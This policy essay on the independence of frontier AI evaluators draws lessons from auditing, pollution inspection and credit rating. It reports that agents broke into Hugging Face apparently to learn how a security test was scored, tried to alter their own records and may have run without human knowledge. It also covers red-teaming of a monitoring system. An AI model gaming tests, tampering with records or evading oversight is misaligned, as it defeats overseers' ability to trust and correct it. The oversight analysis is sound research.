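Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981) explains how an auditor comes to depend on a client. The first audit of a company costs the most because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Auditors compete for new clients by charging less than that first audit costs them, and they expect to earn the money back later. The client can then use the threat of leaving early as leverage, because the auditor would lose those later profits.

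*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. DeAngelo thought large firms would report more honestly. According to *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986), she reasoned that an auditor caught covering up for one client could lose all the others, so its other business acts like a bond that it forfeits for cheating.

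The temptation can be written as an inequality. An evaluator that cares only about money gains by hiding a finding when

$$R>p\times L$$

where *R* is the profit on future fees that it would lose by reporting the finding, *p* is the chance that somebody exposes the cover-up, and *L* is what the evaluator loses if that happens.

Suppose an AI evaluator has three clients and expects to make $10 million from each over the coming years. It discovers a dangerous flaw in one client's model and knows that the client will leave if it reports the flaw. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out and all three clients leave. The expected loss from hiding the flaw is 10% of $30 million, or $3 million. Reporting it would cost $10 million, so the evaluator can expect to make more money by hiding it.

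With 20 such clients, the expected loss from hiding the flaw would be $20 million, and the evaluator would do better to report it. If all clients are the same size, hiding a finding pays whenever the number of clients multiplied by *p* is less than one. An evaluator with three clients therefore needs a chance of exposure above one in three to keep it honest. This is awkward for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers to work for. (All these figures are invented.)

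Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that audits get cheaper with practice. They also found it unclear why having more to lose would make an auditor better at discovering problems. The first objection matters less for the inequality, which holds for any profitable repeat business. The second is fair, because independence does not make an auditor more skilled.

If a third party instead assigns the evaluator and pays it a fixed fee, the developer can no longer take away the $10 million, so *R* falls to zero. The developer could still offer a bribe, but the evaluator would want more than $3 million to risk its $30 million of future work. If random checks raised the chance of exposure to 40%, the bribe would have to exceed $12 million. Bribery is also a crime, whereas a developer can lawfully drop a contractor without giving a reason.

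An evaluator on a fixed fee can still save money by skipping tests, and it will still want to please whoever assigns its work.

### How the Gujarat trial worked

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire certified private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their readings to the state's pollution board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that look strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports.

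But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants, auditors and the board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

The researchers and the board ran a trial in 2009 and 2010 with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

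1. Random assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant could not replace it.
2. A central pool: the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever it reported.
3. Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. Accuracy pay: in the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

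Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants did

Under the old system, auditors reported many more readings within the legal limit than the back-checks found. The table gives that excess for all pollutants, followed by figures for dust from boiler chimneys. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

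| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over back-checks | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

At plants under the old system, 59% of the back-checkers' dust readings were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors'. The auditors had apparently been making up readings that put plants under the limit by a believable margin. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

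Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants in the new one. The difference therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors. Gujarat had certified all of these firms, which suggests that accreditation alone does not ensure honest reporting.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants together, which is easier to quote but doesn't separate the two. The researchers belong to J-PAL, which is a research network.

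The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many of them were so far over the limit that they could improve a lot and still break the law. They were also the most likely to be punished. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports probably changed what plants did because the board was ready to punish the worst polluters, a power that SAFA reportedly lacks.

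The researchers introduced the measures in Gujarat as a package, so the trial does not show whether random assignment would have worked without back-checks, or how much difference the central pool made. Auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution as soon as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay may have helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The trial therefore does not establish that pooled funding keeps inspectors honest.

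Two years may also have been too short for back-checkers and auditors to start colluding. A pollution reading has a right answer, which a second team can check by measuring again ten days later. Back-checkers could repeat an evaluator's tests on an AI model, but if those tests were weak, both teams could reach the same wrong conclusion.

Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. Polluters still fund the audits, but they no longer choose who gets the money.

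### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company, used partnerships to keep large debts off its books and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

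The inequality has to be worked out for the people who make the decision, because their *R* and *L* can differ greatly from the firm's. By DeAngelo's argument, Andersen's size should have protected it. The firm had worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, of which Enron supplied well under 1%, and it had thousands of other clients to lose. But the partner who ran the Enron account in Houston had a much larger share of his career invested in that one client.

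Some people at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, including Carl Bass, one of the firm's in-house accounting experts. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen lost almost everything, the largest *L* a firm can face, and that prospect had not deterred it. Perhaps its partners thought exposure was unlikely, or had persuaded themselves that Enron's accounting was acceptable.

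### The audit regulator and its levy

Congress responded to the frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. But each company still chooses and pays its audit firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, an idea Congress did not adopt.

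The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. Congress thus added back-checks like those in Gujarat but did not change who assigns the auditor.

A compulsory levy supplies most of the PCAOB's money. According to the SEC (2026), the 2026 levy is $306.0 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million and brokerage firms owe the rest. The PCAOB mainly inspects audit firms, which do not pay the levy, and companies must pay it even if they dislike what inspectors wrote about their auditors.

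The levy does not protect the PCAOB from the SEC, which appoints its board members and approves its budget every year. The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and the levy fell 18.4% from the SEC's 2025 figure of $374.9 million. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the levy "functions as a tax" and that regulators should avoid excessive burdens on business. Cutting waste would be good, but outsiders cannot tell from a budget total whether the PCAOB cut waste or inspections.

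In January 2026 the SEC (2026) also named four new members to the PCAOB's board. Dnews' *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens* (2026) notes that the new chairman, Demetrios (Jim) Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY, one of the four big firms whose American audits the PCAOB inspects. He knows how audits work, which is useful in a regulator, but he now oversees the firm where he spent most of his career.

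Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on the files of individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. He set out the plan in June (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and the SEC approved changes to the quality-control rule behind it on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Better systems could improve thousands of audits that inspectors would never have time to read. But inspectors could also miss faulty audits, as nuclear inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the damage there while judging the plant's management.

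The PCAOB has also asked the public what its inspection reports should contain under the new approach (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Three accountants it regulates in Southeast Asia sued in November, saying it had exceeded the limits Congress set when it required them to fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions (Perera, 2026, *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*).

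### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Investors used to pay for bond ratings by subscribing to the rating agencies' publications. In the 1970s the big agencies began charging the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. Charging issuers has the practical advantage that everyone can see the ratings for free. When investors pay, others may copy the ratings without paying.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could show a deal to several agencies, hear roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous. Agencies often earned little if the bank went elsewhere. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% later suffered downgrades, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. (This is the history behind the comparison that Nguyen and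 colleagues make with AI companies funding their own evaluators.)

The fees were not the only cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, and many investors who received no fees from issuers made the same mistake.

Günter Strobl and Han Xia tried to isolate the effect of payment by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. According to Duflo and colleagues, the gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not obviously explain that pattern. But the companies were not randomly assigned, and those that bring an agency a lot of business may differ in other ways, such as being larger.

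A study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored complex debt securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that handled new business. The size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than it used in its ratings.

Reformers tried to change some of these incentives. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the main agencies to agree to charge upfront for their reviews, so that they would be paid even if the bank chose a competitor. Agencies then had less reason to inflate a rating to earn the fee for that deal, but they still had a reason to please the bank if they wanted its next one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC more power to examine the agencies and restricted the other services they could sell to issuers.

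The Senate had voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that was closer to the Gujarat system. It would have created a board to assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final act told the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never put it into effect, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

### When paid inspectors stay honest

Most auditors have never had a scandal like Enron, even though their clients pay them. In *Audit Quality* (2000), Benito Arruñada argues that income spread over many clients is the key private incentive for quality, and that regulators should support such incentives. A clean report from an auditor known for leniency does little to help a company convince a bank. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

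Simunic and Stein reviewed the evidence that investors value an auditor's reputation and found it weak. One study followed 51 listed companies that moved between large and small audit firms in the 1970s. Share prices rose after moves to large firms and fell after moves to small ones, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Large firms charged more than small ones in Australia, but not in an American sample of 397 audits. Large firms may have had lower costs, which would hide any extra charge for reputation.

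Lawsuits can make a bad report cost far more than the lost fees. An investor who relied on a careless audit may be able to sue the auditor, and a large firm has the money to pay. But somebody has to discover the failure and trace a loss to it, which would be hard for victims of a cyberattack who do not know which AI model the attackers used.

Companies can also fund a good inspectorate when the inspectors share the losses. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now check cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie offer it as a model for AI. Its insurance deserves as much attention as its inspections, because an association that insures a boiler loses money if its inspectors are too lenient and the boiler explodes.

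Government inspectors do not always do better. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because people thought the state's own inspections were failing. The researchers later tested more frequent state inspections. According to their grant summary on Grantome, compliance improved only modestly and at a high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

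In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, partly because some of its staff had used leaked lists of planned PCAOB inspections to review the selected audits before the inspectors arrived. The leaks came from people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left it for KPMG. The PCAOB is funded by a compulsory levy, but that did not prevent the leaks. The equivalent in AI would be if an evaluator's employee, hoping for a job at a developer, gave it the held-out tests.

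### Pooling the money for AI evaluation

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. This approach also has supporters in California. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, which they estimate would have been a contribution of about $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators who worked with a single developer would rotate after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

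Choosing evaluators by lottery, as in Gujarat, would make it harder for the fund's managers to favour lenient ones. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model well. If only three could test for a particular danger, a developer would soon know all of them and could offer their staff jobs.

The fund would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator directly by withholding fees, but unless a law made contributions compulsory, the developer could still stop paying the fund. The fund's managers would then face the fee inequality themselves whenever they chose an evaluator that a large contributor disliked.

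## AI evaluators today: access, money and freedom to publish

A pooled fund would have few AI evaluators to hire. The best-known private ones are METR and Apollo Research, and the British and American governments run the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of the four can force a frontier developer to hand over a model. Developers decide which evaluators get access and often have a say in what they publish. Even an evaluator that takes no company money therefore has a reason to keep companies happy.

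### Donations or fees

METR studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is a tax-exempt Delaware nonprofit, according to its *Privacy Notice*, and is funded mostly by donations. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. Its donors include foundations, individuals and AISI, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it extensive free access to their models.

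METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by a frontier developer's employees or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* page. The change is sensible because an employee may own shares whose value depends on a model's release.

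Developers pay METR no fee, but one that dislikes METR's findings can deny it access to the next model. Because METR exists to study frontier models, losing access could hurt it as much as losing a client.

Apollo Research specialises in studying "scheming", in which an AI system pursues aims that it hides from the people in charge of it. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result and does not accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

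In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It also set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Product sales could make Apollo less dependent on evaluation fees. But a frontier developer could then buy both evaluations and software from Apollo, much as Enron bought both auditing and consulting from Arthur Andersen.

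### Testers inside government

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Taxpayers fund it, and unlike private evaluators, it can use the government's knowledge of national security threats. It has no statutory right to test a company's model.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they produce worrying results, human testers spend another week or two on the model. The most thorough studies, which may measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, can take several weeks. All three together could take longer than the 30-day maximum Hassabis proposes.

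In the same text, AISI calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers. Partnership gives its testers access early enough for a company to fix a weakness before release, but it also gives AISI more to lose by being blunt. AISI's early published results did not name the models it had tested.

Although the British government funds AISI, AISI also depends on the US government for access, because most of the models it wants to test are American. The US government at one point blocked AISI's early access to these models and later lifted the block.

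CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. Taxpayers fund CAISI, which tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its leadership and purpose have changed with the government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety".

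CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary put Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls in 2026. A developer that gives CAISI a model is therefore showing it to a department that can take it off the market. That power gives CAISI's findings more force than METR's, but it also gives developers a reason to share less with CAISI than with a nonprofit.

### Who can hold back a finding

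*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what is published. The table shows what is publicly known about each body's position.

| Body | Legal form | Main source of money | Access | Limits on publication |
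|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | Donations, plus free use of companies' models | By agreement, sometimes including internal models | Companies can withhold non-public information |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Fees for its work, among other sources | By agreement | It redacts sensitive material, and other terms depend on the contract |
| AISI | Part of a British ministry | UK taxpayers | By agreement | Terms with developers are mostly private |
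| CAISI | Part of the US Commerce Department | US taxpayers | By agreement | Terms with developers are mostly private |

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, shows how far an evaluator can overcome these limits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. METR sent each company a private report. The companies then approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control.

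METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the four companies it examined plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. METR published this finding even though it was probably unwelcome to the companies. But all four had consented to the examination, and a company with more to hide might refuse.

### The review of the Hugging Face attack

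On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a list of questions for outsiders to investigate after such incidents. The next day, METR agreed with OpenAI, which took part voluntarily, to answer seven questions about the attack. Six were close to those on METR's list, and OpenAI added one on whether the security test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

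Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models to search the records, so the free use served more as a research tool than as payment.

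OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out similar misbehaviour during training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The reviewers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps in draft reports, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a wider set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

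The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR thought a thorough investigation would need. The review's access fell short in two important respects.

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not of the internal model behind nearly all the others |
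| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |

OpenAI said it had shut down the internal model after the attack and that even its own researchers could not use it. That was a sensible precaution, but nobody outside the company could then test how the model would behave in a similar situation.

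### Checking for missing records

The investigators needed to know whether the transcripts covered most of the agents involved. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Suppose that agents responsible for 10% of the messages were missing from the transcripts. The chance that all 100 messages would still have a match is

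$$0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003$$

or about 1 in 38,000. Even a small sample can therefore expose a large gap. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because some transcripts broke off early, it estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

This check resembles a nuclear inspector's comparison of a plant's records with its containers, but both sets of records came from OpenAI. If a company removed an agent's transcript and also deleted its messages, the check would not reveal the loss. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had done so, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. Some agents had also tried to alter their own records. METR found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out others.

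The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, which was too many to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model they were investigating to summarise the evidence. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

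### What OpenAI could remove

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the review without OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private report had contained more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Other evaluators could easily include the same statement. Readers still can't see what was removed, but the evaluator has to say publicly whether it mattered, and omitting the statement would be a warning sign.

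METR published its findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own report, which METR had neither seen in advance nor checked. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been communicating joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the security test was scored. The finding was embarrassing for OpenAI, so the company evidently did not use its redaction power to hide the worst news.

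A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and blamed OpenAI for demanding them. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash, required by law if companies would not offer it. The board can demand records and decide for itself what to investigate. METR had to negotiate, but it thought OpenAI had set a strong precedent. Both judgements are reasonable, because OpenAI allowed far more than it had to, though much less than a crash investigator would expect.

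### The wish to be invited back

METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. This worry influenced its decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though METR stands by its main conclusions. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

Rif Saurous, a member of METR's technical staff, has spoken of "soft pressure" to keep good relations with companies. Barnes has written that METR is not immune from conflicting incentives. This pressure can work even if a developer never threatens anyone. An evaluator may soften a sentence because it honestly believes that a harsher one would prevent the next investigation, and that the public would then learn nothing. Outsiders can't tell which sentences it softened, or by how much.

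### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigators. In Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

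Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had clearly violated its rules on sensitive information, and that their breach of trust went beyond what they had described. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had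 allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

The public has not seen the evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details. But Korbak's job required him to tell outsiders things that most employees could not, so it matters exactly which rule he is accused of breaking. An independent person with access to the evidence could settle that better than an exchange of posts on X.

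The dismissals may make evaluators' work harder whoever is right. An OpenAI employee who gets a question from METR now has a reason to answer briefly or pass it to a lawyer. In August, the investigators relied on staff to explain how OpenAI had assembled the records, and a guarded answer could have misled them.

OpenAI has not cut off METR completely. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Some or all of that work may predate the dismissals, so it is limited evidence of the two organisations' current relationship.

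### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research argued in September that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants each developer to have "embedded" evaluators who publish their assessments and have employee-like access, which Amodei also recommends. Apollo would benefit from selling more of this work, but the dates support its argument, since OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving during training for weeks before the attack.

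Anthropic promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. On 9 October OpenAI was still "finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and expected to announce details within weeks.

On 16 November Apollo Research described a pilot at OpenAI in which six evaluators would spend four months examining training, testing and internal use of models. Apollo promised to publish reports and to be open about the limits of its work. If all six evaluators work full time, they will spend about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If the pilot began when Apollo announced it, it will run until about the middle of March 2027.

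METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published its conclusions in October and November. Such reviews are useful, but they start with the risks the company chose to describe. An embedded evaluator should be able to find problems that nobody has written down.

Both companies' promises remain voluntary, and thezvi thinks neither company has fully kept them. Developers also reasonably worry about their secrets getting out. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for publicly available models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Embedding evaluators reduces this risk because they can work on the developer's own computers, but it also lets the developer control their tools.

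### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much an outside review is worth. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to rely on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor examines and can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one AI system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
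| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, working practices and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor might test a model that the company supplies and accept the company's account of how it trained that model. An AAL-2 auditor might check that account by reading internal records and interviewing staff. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to detect a second, more dangerous model that the company kept on undisclosed computers. Fortune describes this top level as "treaty grade", sufficient for agreements between countries.

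Nuclear inspectors aim for something like AAL-4 and often cannot reach it. In AI, METR had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust in a 2025 review, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer determined to game them. Its investigation at OpenAI went deeper than an ordinary AAL-1 test because it included internal records and staff interviews. But it covered only one incident and relied on OpenAI's word at several points, so it falls short of an AAL-2 audit of the company.

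Brundage and colleagues want every finding to lapse automatically if the developer changes the model or its safeguards in a way that undermines the auditor's assumptions. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from the industry. A body like the audit regulator that Congress created after Enron would oversee the auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo or other organisations that could gain from more auditing. That is hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but it is a reason to have others approve the final standards.

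### AVERI's own money

Brundage published the levels the same week he launched his institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI does not carry out audits itself, so it does not need developers as clients. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

AVERI has accepted money from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage says that such people "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check individual donors' motives. METR avoids the question by refusing gifts from anyone who works at a frontier developer.

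Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures against AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. It would probably do more business if audits became common. AVERI does not judge particular models, so this donor could not buy a passing result for anyone. Its interests could still influence which tests AVERI recommends and how often companies would have to pay for them.

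## Laws that give outside AI evaluators a mandate

The European Commission can already demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses, which METR and AISI cannot do. Illinois and California passed laws on outside AI audits in 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further than either. But most of the American measures let the developer choose and pay its own evaluator, much as a company chooses its auditor.

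| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The Commission | The EU |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027, state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | The developer |
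| California AB 1405 | Enacted, registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | The audited company | The audited company |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress in July 2026 | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer |
| California expert panel | Recommended on 18 November 2026 | Possibly state officials | The developer |
| Australian AI Standards | Announced on 10 November 2026, no draft law | Undecided | Undecided |

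### The EU's power to test models itself

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks found, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

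If the Commission doubts that a developer is complying, it starts by asking for documents. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model from the European market. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

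The Commission appoints the expert, so the developer cannot replace one it dislikes. But the Act does not require the Commission to test every model before release, so a dangerous model could be on sale for months before the Commission examined it. A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the Act, and an internal model ran nearly all the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission also has no duty to publish its evaluations and must protect trade secrets, so outsiders may learn of an adverse finding only if it leads to a penalty.

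### Illinois audits what a company has promised

Illinois SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. From 2028, it must also hire an auditor every year to check its compliance.

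The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, apart from the audit fee, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking, which would make it harder to compare long documents.

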